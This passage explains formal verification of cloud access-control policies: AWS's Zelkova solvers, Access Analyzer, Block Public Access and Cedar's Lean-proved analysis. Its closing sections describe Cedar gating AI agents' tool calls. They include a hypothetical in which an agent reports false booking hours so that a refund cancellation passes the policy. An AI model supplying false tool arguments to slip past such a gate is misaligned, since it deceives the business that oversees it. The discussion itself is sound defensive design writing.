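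Zelkova runs three solvers at the same time and uses the first answer. Z3 and CVC4 are general-purpose solvers. The third, Z3Automata, is AWS's own extension of Z3 for regular expressions. The authors counted which solver was fastest in a million checks with each result:

| Result | Z3 | CVC4 | Z3Automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | 965,092 | 34,908 | 0 |
| Satisfiable | 959,543 | 39,932 | 525 |

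Z3 finishes first about 96% of the time, but AWS runs other solvers too because a small change in a formula can turn a quick problem into one that a solver never finishes. For example, Z3 and CVC4 both fail to determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see that none does, because a string that matches the first pattern starts with an a and has at least four b's, one directly after the a and one at the end, while the second pattern needs only three.

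Z3Automata converts each pattern into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one character at a time and has a fixed number of states. It can merge two automata into one that accepts exactly the strings that match the first pattern and not the second. It then only has to check whether any path through the merged automaton ends in acceptance. This check always finishes, although the automata can become very large. Z3Automata was fastest in only 525 of the million satisfiable checks, but the other two solvers would never have finished many of those, and Zelkova runs enough checks that such cases occur every day.

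One disadvantage of using the first answer is that the other solvers would not correct a faulty solver that finished first with a wrong answer.

If all the solvers run out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova can't translate, the answer is "unknown", which isn't evidence either way. A program that checks whether a file store is closed to the public should treat "unknown" as "no", because treating it as "yes" would make its check unsound. However, the program may then block a safe policy.

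Many of the questions Zelkova answered in 2018 came from other software. AWS Config, a service that audits customers' settings, ran a check whenever a policy changed, and Amazon's security tools regularly scanned its internal accounts and opened a ticket for each violation. Dunham, who leads the AWS team for this kind of analysis, reports in *Zelkova* that the tool was processing over a billion solver queries a day five years after its launch.

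### Several policies at once

Zelkova analyses one policy or compares two, but AWS often consults several policies about the same request. A file store can have a policy that lists who may use it, and a user can have one that lists what they may do. A company's central administrators can add policies that limit everyone. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that Zelkova's answers about the individual policies are not enough to work out AWS's decision.

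In their example, a role called Ace (an identity that people or programs can take on) belongs to AWS account 111 and wants to read from Photo, a file store in account 222. Because two accounts are involved, both sides have to agree. Photo's policy doesn't have to name Ace, however. It can give access to account 111 as a whole and leave it to that account's administrator to pass the access on. The authors consider three cases:

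| Case | Photo's policy | Does Photo's policy allow Ace by name? | Does Ace's own policy allow the read? | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Allows account 111 | No | No | Deny |
| B | None | No | Yes | Deny |
| C | Allows account 111 | No | Yes | Allow |

The two middle columns show Zelkova's answers about Ace. These answers are the same in cases B and C, but AWS's decisions differ, so no rule for combining the two answers can be right in both cases.

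The solution is to ask about Photo's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with the whole account. Let *I* be the formula for Ace's own policy and *R* the formula for Photo's policy. AWS allows the request when

*I*(Ace) ∧ (*R*(Ace) ∨ *R*(account 111)),

provided that no deny statement in either policy matches. In case C, *I*(Ace) is true, *R*(Ace) is false and *R*(account 111) is true, so the formula is true. In case B there is no policy for Photo, so both *R* terms are false and AWS refuses the request.

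Real cases involve more kinds of policies and longer chains of access passed from one principal to another. To analyze them, Barnett and colleagues designed a small language for describing how AWS's authorization engine, the software that decides whether to allow each request, combines policies. A person can match each line of the description with a line of the engine's code. Their tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, turns the description into a formula and uses Zelkova's translation for each individual policy. They did not translate the engine's source code directly because it was written for speed, to make about a billion decisions a second, and the resulting formulas would have been hard to solve. AWS's documentation is readable but too loose to compare with the code.

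To test the description, they generated about 1,500 cases covering the combinations of policy types and whether each policy allows the request, explicitly denies it or does not mention it. They ran the cases through their model, the real engine and a program they wrote from AWS's documentation. The model and the engine agreed on every case. The program gave wrong answers in two kinds of cases, and AWS has since changed the documentation. One kind involved deny statements that apply to everyone except a list of named principals. AWS now warns customers not to use such statements for users who also have a "permissions boundary", a policy that limits what other policies can grant them.

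These results are good evidence, though not proof, that the model is right about how policies combine. They provide little evidence about how it handles the contents of a single policy. The researchers deliberately left those details out of the tests and relied on Zelkova's translation, which AWS had used for over seven years and tested heavily. The evidence that the formulas match the engine therefore comes from testing and experience.

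The larger analysis is a little slower. In a sample of a million requests, the median time was 182 milliseconds, and 99% took at most 349 milliseconds. One of Amazon's security tools had merged policies in its own way before passing them to Zelkova. On 3,819 of its requests, the new analysis gave the same answers and took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The tool's team switched anyway, partly because the new model had been compared with the real engine and partly because it covers more types of policies.

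Amazon's teams send the analyzer about two million requests a week. The security tool uses it to find every principal that can reach sensitive data, such as payment and health records. Another tool checks that proposed changes to the central policies don't open access that should stay closed or remove permissions that applications need.

A third use is close to checking a plan. Some AWS services set up resources in a customer's account automatically, and an unexpected policy can stop the setup halfway. One such service now sends all the relevant policies to the analyzer before it starts, to check that each action it needs will be allowed. If an action would be blocked, the service's staff can sort out the policy with the customer first. But the analyzer checks each action against the policies it receives, so it would not account for an early action, such as attaching a new policy, changing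 what a later one may do.

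## Who decides what to ask of a policy

Zelkova can compare any two policies, but somebody has to choose which comparison to make. A solver will not show that outsiders can read the course folder unless somebody has it check. A policy's owner can state the property to check by writing a boundary policy. AWS can also define a property, such as "public", for all its customers. Its Access Analyzer service needs no stated property. It lists who has access, and the owner decides which entries are intended.

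### Writing the property as a policy

Backes and colleagues work through a boundary policy for the cs240 folder, which everyone can read apart from the one file closed to students. The university's administrator and security lead settle on a rule that people may read files only from a private network that the university owns. They write it as two statements:

- Allow everyone to read any file, if the request comes from the university's network.
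- Allow everyone to do anything other than read.

The second statement is safe, despite looking reckless, because nobody ever attaches this policy to a folder. It serves only as a boundary for comparison, and the check passes if the boundary allows every request that the real policy allows. Default deny applies to the boundary too, so without the second statement it would deny all uploads. A policy that let a teaching assistant upload an exam would then fail a check that is only about reading.

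With *a* for the action and *n* for the network, the boundary is

(*a* = read ∧ *n* = university) ∨ *a* ≠ read,

which is equivalent to *a* = read → *n* = university, the rule itself. A violation is a request that the folder's policy allows and for which *a* = read ∧ *n* ≠ university, including any request that comes from no private network at all. The folder's policy doesn't mention networks, so a visitor who reads the class roster from home is a violation and the check fails. If the administrator adds the network condition to the allow statement, the formula becomes contradictory and the check passes.

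Passing the check proves only that the policy obeys this one rule. A visitor inside the university's network can still read the roster, and a policy that lets anyone on the internet delete the exam would also pass, because the boundary allows everything except reading from outside the network. A policy that denies everything satisfies any upper limit, so the university may also want a lower limit, such as "students can read Exam.pdf". Zelkova checks a lower limit by testing the implication in the other direction. GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, uses such a check to confirm that a new customer's policy gives GuardDuty the permissions it needs.

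AWS has offered customers such comparisons since announcing them in *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023). A team can run the check whenever a developer changes a policy and stop the deployment if it fails. In its sample boundaries, AWS recommends starting with a statement that allows everything and then denying exactly the access the check is meant to detect. One sample denies permission to change the access policy of a sensitive file store. A policy exceeds that boundary only if it grants that permission, and whoever writes the boundary doesn't have to list every other permission.

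People can still get a boundary wrong. AWS gives the example of one that denies all S3 actions on a sensitive file store. Some S3 actions, such as listing all the stores in an account, don't apply to any particular store. The check doesn't account for this, so a harmless policy that allows listing fails because the check counts an impossible request to "list" the sensitive store as a violation. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the checks also have no information about which accounts belong to which organization, and they fail a policy when the result is inconclusive.

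Customers who don't want to write a boundary can list actions or resources that a policy must not grant access to. They can also use the policy's previous version as the boundary, so that any edit that grants new access fails the check. This takes almost no thought, but it accepts every mistake in the old version. AWS (2024) later added ready-made checks for public access and for access to critical resources.

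### What "public" means

Block Public Access requires no specification from the customer. When it is on, S3 refuses to attach a policy that would make a file store public. Since April 2023, AWS has switched it on automatically for every new store. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, describe the exact definition of "public" as the central design decision. The definition had to match customers' intuitions, be precise enough for a proof, and need no extra information from them.

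The number of people a policy admits doesn't determine whether it is public, and neither does the number of restrictions. A policy that admits one organization may cover hundreds of thousands of users, but few customers would call it public. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* describes a policy that requires the user to be named Alice, carry the label "finance", belong to some organization, use two-factor authentication and an encrypted connection, and come from a particular address on a private network. This policy is public because any stranger can open an AWS account, create a user named Alice, add the label and set up the rest.

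AWS's definition of "public" therefore depends on which restrictions a stranger can't satisfy. One customer controls each account, so if a policy names an account, AWS infers that the owner trusts it. A policy that grants access to every Andrew is public because nobody controls that name, but a policy that grants access to every Andrew in account 111122223333 is not. S3 assumes that a policy is public unless it grants access only to the kinds of values listed in AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, which include particular accounts, organizations and private networks, generally without wildcards.

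The check removes everything that the policy grants to trusted entities and tests whether the policy still allows any request. If it allows none, the policy has the property that Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) call "Trust Safety" in *Block Public Access*. They report that the tool can usually establish this property from the policy's text without running a solver.

Because AWS infers trust from the policy itself, the check can't detect misplaced trust. If an administrator mistypes an account number, a stranger gets access, but the check still doesn't classify the policy as public. The definition of "public" also varies slightly within AWS. If a policy lets everyone perform an action that S3 doesn't support, Block Public Access treats the policy as public in case S3 adds the action later, while Access Analyzer may not.

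### Counting addresses

Network addresses were harder to fit into this definition. One company may own all 16.8 million addresses that begin with 19, so treating each address as a separate entity would make its policy look public. But if every range named in a policy counted as trusted, a customer could list enough ranges to cover the internet without the policy counting as public. After talking to customers, AWS decided that a policy is public if, leaving aside its trusted parts, it accepts requests from more than 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 addresses. That is the size of a /8 range, in which all addresses share their first eight bits, and the largest block that a single entity owns.

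D'Antoni and colleagues illustrate the count with a policy of four statements:

- Allow anyone in account 444455556666, from 201.0.0.0/7.
- Allow any user named Alice, from 14.0.0.0/7.
- Allow any user named Bob, from 20.0.0.0/7.
- Deny everyone from 14.0.0.0/8.

The first statement names a trusted account, so it can be set aside. Anyone can create an identity named Alice or Bob, so only the addresses restrict access. A /7 range is twice the size of a /8, so Alice's range covers addresses beginning with 14 or 15, and Bob's covers those beginning with 20 or 21.

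| Addresses beginning with | How many | Does the policy allow any request? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2²⁴ | No |
| 15 | 2²⁴ | Yes, from an Alice |
| 20 or 21 | 2²⁵ | Yes, from a Bob |

The total is 2²⁴ + 2²⁵, or about 50 million, so the policy is public. Without Bob's statement, the total would be exactly 2²⁴ and the policy would not be public.

An SMT solver finds one solution and isn't designed to count them all, so the researchers group addresses that the policy treats alike, as in the table. The solver tests one address from each group, adds the group's size if the policy allows a request from that address, and compares the sum with the threshold. One of Zelkova's solvers can't do this arithmetic, so the researchers also wrote a version that works out in advance which combinations of groups would exceed the threshold. In this example, these are 14 together with 15, 20 alone, or 21 alone.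 In a test on 700,000 policies containing network addresses, the arithmetic version exceeded its three-second time limit 13 times and the other version 7 times. Both took 8 milliseconds on average.

The threshold for calling a policy public is a convention, and it can be wrong in either direction. For example, a policy that admits 16 million home users of one internet provider falls below the threshold, though many people would call that policy public.

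### Listing who has access

Block Public Access deals with one kind of mistake. A company may also want to find a former supplier whose account still has access, but AWS treats a named account as trusted. To find the supplier with a boundary policy, an administrator would have to think of this risk, express it formally and interpret the result. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues argue in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* that these steps make formal analysis too difficult for many users. The result is a single yes or no, which doesn't tell the administrator whether the boundary was the right one. According to AWS's *One click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020), specifications had until then come from experts, consultants, general rules and templates. By 2022, AWS's team had concluded that end users will not write specifications.

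IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019, answers the question "who has access?" instead of "is this policy correct?". Gacek, in *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, describes this as inverting the usual process, since the tool finds the properties first and customers then say which ones they intended. The method behind it is called stratified predicate abstraction. Take a policy with three statements:

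- Allow requests from network A or network B.
- Allow requests from organization 2.
- Deny requests from network B, unless they come from organization 1.

The policy mentions two networks and two organizations. All other networks are alike as far as this policy is concerned, and so are all other organizations. The endless variety of possible requests therefore reduces to nine groups:

| | Organization 1 | Organization 2 | Any other |
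|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Network B** | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| **Any other** | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

This grouping is the "predicate abstraction". Zelkova could test all nine groups and report the five that the policy allows. But the three results in the top row would be the same, since the organization makes no difference on network A. The number of groups would also grow very quickly with more fields and values.

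The "stratified" method starts with the broadest description and divides it only when necessary:

1. It begins with "anyone, from anywhere" and uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows a request that involves none of the named networks or organizations. It does not, so the description is too broad.
2. It tries four narrower descriptions: network A, network B, organization 1 and organization 2. Network A becomes a finding, because the policy allows requests from there by an unnamed organization. Organization 2 becomes one too, because the policy allows its requests from an unnamed network. The other two are still too broad.
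3. It combines the remaining descriptions. The only combination that the existing findings don't cover is network B with organization 1. The policy allows it, so this becomes the last finding.

After six queries, the owner sees three findings: network A, organization 2, and organization 1 on network B. Every request the policy allows falls under at least one of them. An owner who accepts each finding can therefore accept the policy without working out how its statements interact.

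The summary slightly overstates the access, because "Organization 2" includes its requests from network B, which the policy denies. An exact finding would need an exception, and exceptions make policies hard to read. With the inexact summary, though, an owner may try to fix access that nobody has.

To evaluate the method, the researchers took 1,387 policies at random from those in use and set aside any with fewer than ten possible findings. That left 165, so about 88% of the policies were already simple. For 85% of the harder ones, the list contained at most half of the possible findings, and for 64% it contained at most a fifth. The method had to query 22% of the possible findings for the median policy, and all of them for 15% of the policies. Each finding took less than 430 milliseconds on average, except in one policy, where it took 2,267. The method is fast and usually shortens the list,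 but it also depends on people recognizing unintended findings, and these results don't show whether they do.

AWS shortens the list further with a "zone of trust", normally the customer's own account or organization. Access Analyzer reports only access from outside it. Owners archive findings about access they intended and edit the policy to remove any reported access they didn't intend. The service repeats the analysis whenever a policy changes. *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (2025) looks at using language models to summarize policies. These summaries may be easier to read, but without a separate check, they could omit requests that the policy allows.

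### A company with its own property

Stedi, a company whose software stores and processes business data on AWS, promises that its staff can never access customers' data. Block Public Access doesn't help with this, because Stedi needs to keep out known employees rather than the public. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a checker that Stedi built on Z3, following the published account of Zelkova.

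The checker compares a role's policy *P* with a set of test permissions *T*, such as reading and writing any file. It reports one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | What the role can do |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Everything in *T* |
| Prohibited | Nothing in *T* |
| Inconclusive | Usually, some of *T* but not all |

Stedi ran this test on roles that don't belong to customers. The team expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones, but found one inconclusive role that could read any file and write none. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the checker had too little evidence for a definite decision. But permission to read any file is a clear warning when the promise is that staff can never read customers' data. The solver worked correctly, but the question combined two permissions that Stedi needed to consider separately. Separate tests would have returned "allowed" for reading and "prohibited"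 for writing.

Stedi also had to handle employees who take on one role, use it to take on another, and eventually reach a role inside a customer's account. It copies its organization-wide policies into each customer's account and checks the roles there, rather than searching for such chains. The checker doesn't handle conditions or the policies attached to resources. These are serious gaps, because a file store's own policy can give access to someone from another account. In a test on 1,000 generated policies, 90% of checks took less than 265 milliseconds, but the slowest took over 12 seconds, and the team had seen others take a minute or more.

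### Is a proof necessary?

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, presented at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) argued that automated reasoning and formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for AWS policies. Kaushik, a student who had worked on a simplified version of Zelkova, still encouraged companies to adopt such tools, with realistic expectations of their value.

Some of AWS's own results support this view. After the tool removed the trusted parts of D'Antoni and colleagues' 700,000 policies, only 225,215 still needed analysis, so simple text processing settled about two thirds of them. Most of the policies in the Access Analyzer sample were also simple.

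But simple checks can fail on the remaining policies, and a security team can't easily tell in advance which those are. Backes and colleagues call customers' pattern-matching scripts unsound, and such a script can miss problems like the message queue that anyone could write to. Checks that ignore deny statements also produce false alarms, and people stop reading alarms that are usually false. One of AWS's examples allows everyone to read a file store and then denies everyone outside one organization, so the store isn't public. The control described in Turbot's *Trusted Access Guardrails* ignores deny statements, so it can't identify this policy as safe. Securosis' *Block Public Access Without Pissing People Off*, a security practitioner's account, says a file store can be exposed in so many ways that AWS itself needs automated reasoning to detect them.

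Block Public Access combines a check of the policy's text with a solver. It accepts a policy on its text alone only when no untrusted access remains, and uses the solver for the rest. AWS's customers don't have to build the solver, so they have little reason to use a less thorough check. The case for building one in-house is weaker, as Stedi's missing features suggest.

Kaushik's other criticism is harder to answer. Verification is only as strong as its specification, and broad specifications are hard to write in an interface that compares how permissive two policies are. A better solver would not have helped the university, whose boundary needed a statement allowing almost everything just to express a rule about reading, or Stedi, whose team asked a slightly wrong question about its most important promise.

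### Shared and private rules

AWS could spend years refining the meaning of "public" because millions of customers share it. When network addresses didn't fit the definition, AWS's researchers fixed it once for everybody. The airline's refund rule belongs to one company, so no cloud provider will work out where the refund amounts must come from. The airline has to state the rule itself and find its own mistakes. The 24-hour rule would at least fit into a boundary policy that allows everything and then denies cancellations of bookings more than 24 hours old.

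The airline could also use a tool that, like Access Analyzer, lists what its agent can do. A manager who has never written a formula would know what to do about an entry such as "can refund any amount that the customer types". But Access Analyzer can make its list because AWS's policies already have an exact meaning, and the airline would first need an equally exact description of its agent's abilities.

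## How Cedar makes the analysis itself provable

An analyser is a program, so it can contain mistakes. Confidence in Zelkova's translation comes from testing and years of use. AWS wanted a proof that the analysis is correct for Cedar, its newer open-source policy language.

Such a proof needs an exact definition of what every policy means and a way to translate policies into formulas without ever changing that meaning. Cedar's developers made both easier to achieve by leaving out language features that would have prevented them.

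### Entities, schemas and the validator

Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, uses the example of an online school with two policies:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"take", resource in Category::"CS")
when { resource.level == "100" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"take", resource in Category::"Premium")
unless { principal has premiumPlan };
```

The first policy lets everyone take introductory computer science courses. The second stops users without a premium plan from taking premium courses. Cedar combines permit and forbid policies the same way AWS's older language combines allow and deny statements.

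Users, courses and categories are "entities". An entity can have attributes, such as a course's level, and can belong to other entities. For example, a course belongs to a category, which may belong to a wider one. The word "in" covers membership at any depth.

The school also writes a schema, which lists the types of entities and their attributes. Every course has a level, a user may or may not have a premium plan, and only a user can take a course. Before anyone uses the policies, Cedar's validator checks them against the schema. It rejects a policy that misspells "level" or reads an optional attribute without first checking that it exists.

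These checks matter because the engine ignores a policy whose evaluation fails, as Cedar's security documentation explains. A failing forbid policy therefore doesn't deny the request, which is the same problem as in Rego. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Cedar* that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as reading an attribute that doesn't exist, on data that fits the schema. A few other errors remain possible, such as a sum exceeding the largest number Cedar can represent.

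### What the language leaves out

Cedar has no general loops. A policy can't read a file, access the network or store anything for the next request. It can match text with the wildcard `*` but not with regular expressions.

These restrictions mean that Cedar cannot express OPA's limit on a Terraform plan, because that policy adds up weights over a list of changes of any length. The application would have to compute the score itself and send it with the request.

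Every Cedar expression has a direct counterpart in the solver's language. A whole number becomes a string of 64 bits, and text, sets and records become the solver's own equivalents. An attribute such as a course's level becomes a function from courses to text, and the solver can assign the function's values. The types in the schema determine which counterpart to use, so the analysis accepts only policies that have passed the validator.

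Cutler and colleagues designed this translation to be sound, complete and decidable. A class of questions is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right answer, though not necessarily quickly.

The hardest part was handling the membership of entities in other entities. For example, the condition "team A is in team B, and team B is in team A" can never be true, because Cedar doesn't allow circular membership. But if a solver can assign each team any set of ancestors (the teams it belongs to, directly or indirectly), it can make A and B ancestors of each other and report a counterexample that could never occur.

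The obvious remedy is to add rules that no team belongs to itself and that membership carries over from one level to the next. But rules about every possible team make the problem undecidable, and the solver may then time out or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues noticed that a Cedar expression, having no general loops, can look at only a finite number of entities, and that a program can list them from the expression's text. It is enough to state the rules for those. Here they are

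A ∉ anc(A), B ∉ anc(B),

B ∈ anc(A) → anc(B) ⊆ anc(A),

A ∈ anc(B) → anc(A) ⊆ anc(B).

If the condition were true, B would be in anc(A), so everything in anc(B) would also be in anc(A), including A itself. The first rule excludes that, so the solver correctly returns "unsatisfiable".

### Why Rego is harder

Rego policies can search through tables of any size, so there is no short list of the items a policy might read. They can also call functions that fetch web pages, whose contents can't be predicted by any formula over the input. Regular expressions and graph searches make the policies even harder to analyse. Rego also has no fixed notion of "allow" or "deny", so an analyser would first need to know which rule the application queries.

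Cutler and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide whether two programs in Datalog, Rego's parent language, are equivalent. The usual proof relies on recursive rules, which OPA rejects. But equivalence is undecidable in Rego too, because Rego combines negation with searches through arbitrary tables. An analyser could still handle a restricted part of Rego, or all of it if it sometimes returned "unknown".

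Cedar is also faster than Rego, with median decision times 43 to 81 times shorter on three sample applications. All three applications involve nested groups, which Cedar handles directly and Rego has to search for, so the gap may be smaller for other policies.

In 2024, AWS hired the security firm Trail of Bits to compare the risks of several policy languages, including Cedar and Rego. Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* describes a set of tests that another firm, Doyensec, developed from that comparison. Cedar passed two tests about undefined values that Rego failed. Rego also failed a test of whether deny rules still apply after an error, and the testers predicted that Cedar would fail it too, presumably because Cedar skips policies that produce errors. Teleport paid for the work, and its own engine was among those tested. Several results are predictions, and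 the testers advise against using the results to rank the engines.

### Proofs about a model, tests of the code

Cedar's developers wrote the language twice, once as a production engine in Rust and once as a model in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) call this method "verification-guided development" in *How We Built Cedar*. The model had 1,673 lines, against 15,693 for the Rust code, which also contains optimizations, more detailed error messages and some parts that the model leaves out.

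One theorem about the model is that a satisfied forbid always leads to a denial:

(some forbid policy is true of the request) → decision = deny.

The proof is short. The model collects the permits and forbids that the request satisfies, and it returns "allow" only if there is at least one permit and no forbids. A single satisfied forbid therefore makes the model return "deny". Lean checks every step of this proof, and people have to trust only the small part of Lean that does the checking.

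The validator theorem was much harder to prove. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that the proof took 4,686 lines and 18 person-days. Working on the proof exposed four bugs, one of which could make the validator run forever. Random testing had missed that bug because it was very unlikely to generate the inputs that trigger it.

A theorem about the model applies to the Rust code only if the two agree. AWS could have run the Lean version in production, but Disselkoen and colleagues judged that it would be hard to debug and that too few programmers know Lean. They also thought the tools for proving properties of Rust code directly weren't yet good enough. Instead, they compare the two versions on millions of random inputs every day, and AWS doesn't release a new version of Cedar until its model, proofs and tests are up to date.

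Purely random inputs would be nearly useless, since most policies would refer to things that don't exist. The test program therefore generates a schema first, then entities that fit it, and then policies and requests about those entities. Even so, about a third of the conditions it generated were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced that share to a tenth.

This testing, together with random tests of parts that have no model, found 21 bugs. In one case, the Rust code accepted network addresses containing octal (base-eight) numbers and the model didn't. A program that reads 010 as octal gets 8, and one that ignores the leading zero gets 10, so the two could identify different networks as the source of a request. The Rust code and the model also measured the length of a text differently, and the developers dropped that feature before release. In a talk also titled *Cedar*, Torlak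 (2024) gave higher totals of 6 bugs found through proofs and 26 through testing.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. The most worrying was in the Rust code for "in", the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group. The tests never generated an input that revealed it. The developers have fixed all nine, but agreement on millions of inputs is still weaker evidence than a proof.

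### Proving new analyses correct

Cedar Analysis is AWS's open-source tool for analysing Cedar policies. It can compare two sets of policies, and can also find policies that never have any effect. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application in which people may view their own photos and any public ones. A developer splits this policy into three: owners may view their photos, everyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive. The third policy is a forbid, which overrides every permit, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. When the developer removes the forbid and excludes private files from the second permit, the tool reports that the two versions are equivalent.

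Each analysis combines several steps, and any of them could be wrong. By 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved the translation correct only on paper, and there was no proven method for turning a solver's answer back into a request that a person could examine. SymCert provides a Lean proof that the translation is correct and a method, also proved in Lean, for recovering such a request.

In the online school, an administrator might check whether the first policy denies everything, which would suggest a mistake. The solver finds an allowed request for a course named "Lean 101" in the computer science category. But its answer also includes every possible category and places them all inside a category named "All", including "All" itself. This membership is circular, and real data can't be infinite. SymCert keeps the memberships of the entities that the policy uses, deletes all others, and discards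 whatever the example doesn't need. This leaves a request from a user, Alice, to take "Lean 101", with a small and valid set of data.

The central theorem is that a formula and its policy always give the same result. Torlak first tried to prove this in one piece. The attempt took about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar, and the proof was fragile. SymCert instead splits the theorem into two equalities. Let *e* be a condition in a policy, let "compile" translate it into a formula, and let "fill" replace the formula's unknowns with particular values. Then

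fill(compile(*e*, unknowns)) = compile(*e*, values) = evaluate(*e*, values).

The first equality means that substituting the values before or after the translation gives the same result. The second means that translating a condition whose values are all known gives the same result as evaluating it with the engine. Each equality can be proved one operator at a time, and other parts of SymCert reuse these smaller proofs.

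The proofs still took 505 hours, compared with 158 for the code they are about, and they fill nearly 22,000 lines. But AWS had to do most of this work only once. Torlak then built five analyses:

- whether a set of policies denies everything
- whether it allows everything
- whether one set allows everything that another does
- whether two sets are equivalent
- whether two sets have no allowed request in common

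All five took 39 lines and less than an hour to write, and proving them sound and complete took seven hours. When dates and times were added to Cedar, a developer new to Lean extended SymCert to support them in eight days.

The analyses are also fast. On eight sample applications, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The largest sample, with 15 policies, took 448 queries and seven seconds in all. The tool found probable mistakes in three of the eight, such as a policy that another one made redundant. These samples are too small to show how the tool would handle thousands of policies.

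The theorems assume that the solver, CVC5, and the 566 lines of code that communicate with it work correctly. The service that AWS runs is a Rust version of SymCert, which has not been proved correct. AWS tests it against the Lean version every day, as it does with the engine.

### An exception that looks stricter

AWS uses Cedar to control the tool calls of AI agents, and a post from May 2026, AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, shows how easily a reader can misjudge a change. A shop's agent may give a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone then adds a condition to the exception. In simplified form, the new policy is:

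```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ApplyBulkDiscount", resource)
when { context.quantity >= 50 }
unless { context.limitedEdition && context.quantity > 200 };
```

The policy has gained a condition, so it looks stricter. But the condition narrows the exception, and the permit now covers more orders. Let *q* be the quantity, and let *L* mean that the order includes a limited-edition product. The two versions are

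Old: *q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬*L*

New: *q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *q* > 200).

To compare them, the tool has the solver look for a request that only one version allows:

| Query | What it reduces to | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New ∧ ¬Old | *L* ∧ 50 ≤ *q* ≤ 200 | Satisfiable, for example with *q* = 73 |
| Old ∧ ¬New | ¬*L* ∧ *L* ∧ *q* > 200 | Unsatisfiable |

An order of 73 limited-edition items used to be refused a discount and now gets one. No order has lost its discount, so the tool reports that the new version is "more permissive". Nobody changed the shop's refund policy, so the tool reports "equivalent" for refunds.

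A test suite might well have missed this, because a developer testing the new condition would probably try limited-edition orders above 200 items, which both versions refuse.

### What the proofs take for granted

The tool gives the same result whether the shop meant to allow discounts on medium-sized orders of limited editions or allowed them by mistake. SymCert's theorems guarantee that the formula matches the policy, but they can't show whether the policy is what the shop wanted. According to Cedar's documentation, the user is responsible for making sure it is, and for writing a schema that correctly describes the data.

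A change to the schema can invalidate an earlier result. Cutler and colleagues describe a policy that lets certain users perform any action in a list containing "write" and "triage". Splitting it into two policies, one for each action, makes no difference at first. But if someone later adds an action to the schema as a member of "write", only the original policy allows it.

The proofs also assume that the application supplies a record for every entity mentioned in the request, the policies or the other records. Suppose an airline forbids cancelling any reservation marked as flown, and an analysis proves that its policies never allow such a cancellation. If the application omits the reservation's record, Cedar can't read the mark, so the forbid policy produces an error and Cedar skips it. A separate permit policy may then allow the cancellation.

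Even complete data can be false. In another of AWS's discount policies, the customer's status comes from a login token, which the language model can't alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. The airline's 24-hour rule would be easy to write in Cedar, with the hours since booking as part of the context. But if the airline took the hours from the agent, and the agent reported 10 for a booking made 30 hours ago, Cedar would allow the cancellation without violating any of its theorems. To prevent this, the airline would have to compute the hours from its own booking records.

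## Checking each tool call before it runs

In December 2025 AWS began using Cedar to control AI agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a preview of Policy, the part of the AgentCore platform for running agents that decides which tool calls they may make. Policy treats a tool call as an access request, so AWS could reuse Cedar's engine, validator and analysis. Policy became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

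A gate is a check between an agent and its tools that allows or blocks each call before it runs. In AgentCore, the gate is a service called the Gateway. A language model can act only through tool calls, so the gate works the same way whether the model made a mistake or an attacker manipulated it.

Suppose a customer signs in to an online shop and asks its agent for a $430 refund. The agent calls the tool ProcessRefund with the amount 430. In the Cedar request, the principal is the customer, with labels from the login token, such as "Gold" for the customer's tier. The action is ProcessRefund, the resource is the gateway, and the context holds the tool's arguments and the current time. Once a company attaches policies to its gateway, the gateway refuses every call that no policy permits.

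Cedar also needs a schema, which AgentCore generates from the tools' descriptions, since these list each tool's name and arguments. The validator can then reject a policy that refers to a nonexistent tool or contains a misspelled argument. Administrators can write the policies in Cedar or describe them in English for a language model to translate.

### Where the solver comes in

When the refund call reaches the gateway, every value in it is known. The engine only has to compare 430 with the limit in the policy, which is evaluation and needs no solver. Analysis is useful earlier, before anyone knows which calls the agent will make.

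| Moment | What is known | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A team attaches policies to the gateway | The policies and the schema | Analysis with a solver |
| An agent asks which tools exist | The policies, but no arguments yet | Partial evaluation |
| An agent calls a tool | Every value in the request | Evaluation |

The middle row works like partial evaluation in OPA. If the gateway would deny every call to a tool, whatever the arguments, it leaves that tool off the list it sends to the agent. AWS presents this as an extra layer of protection, because a model can't try to use a tool it hasn't been shown. A model might still guess the tool's name, but the gateway would deny the call. The main benefit is probably that the agent doesn't waste time on steps it can't carry out.

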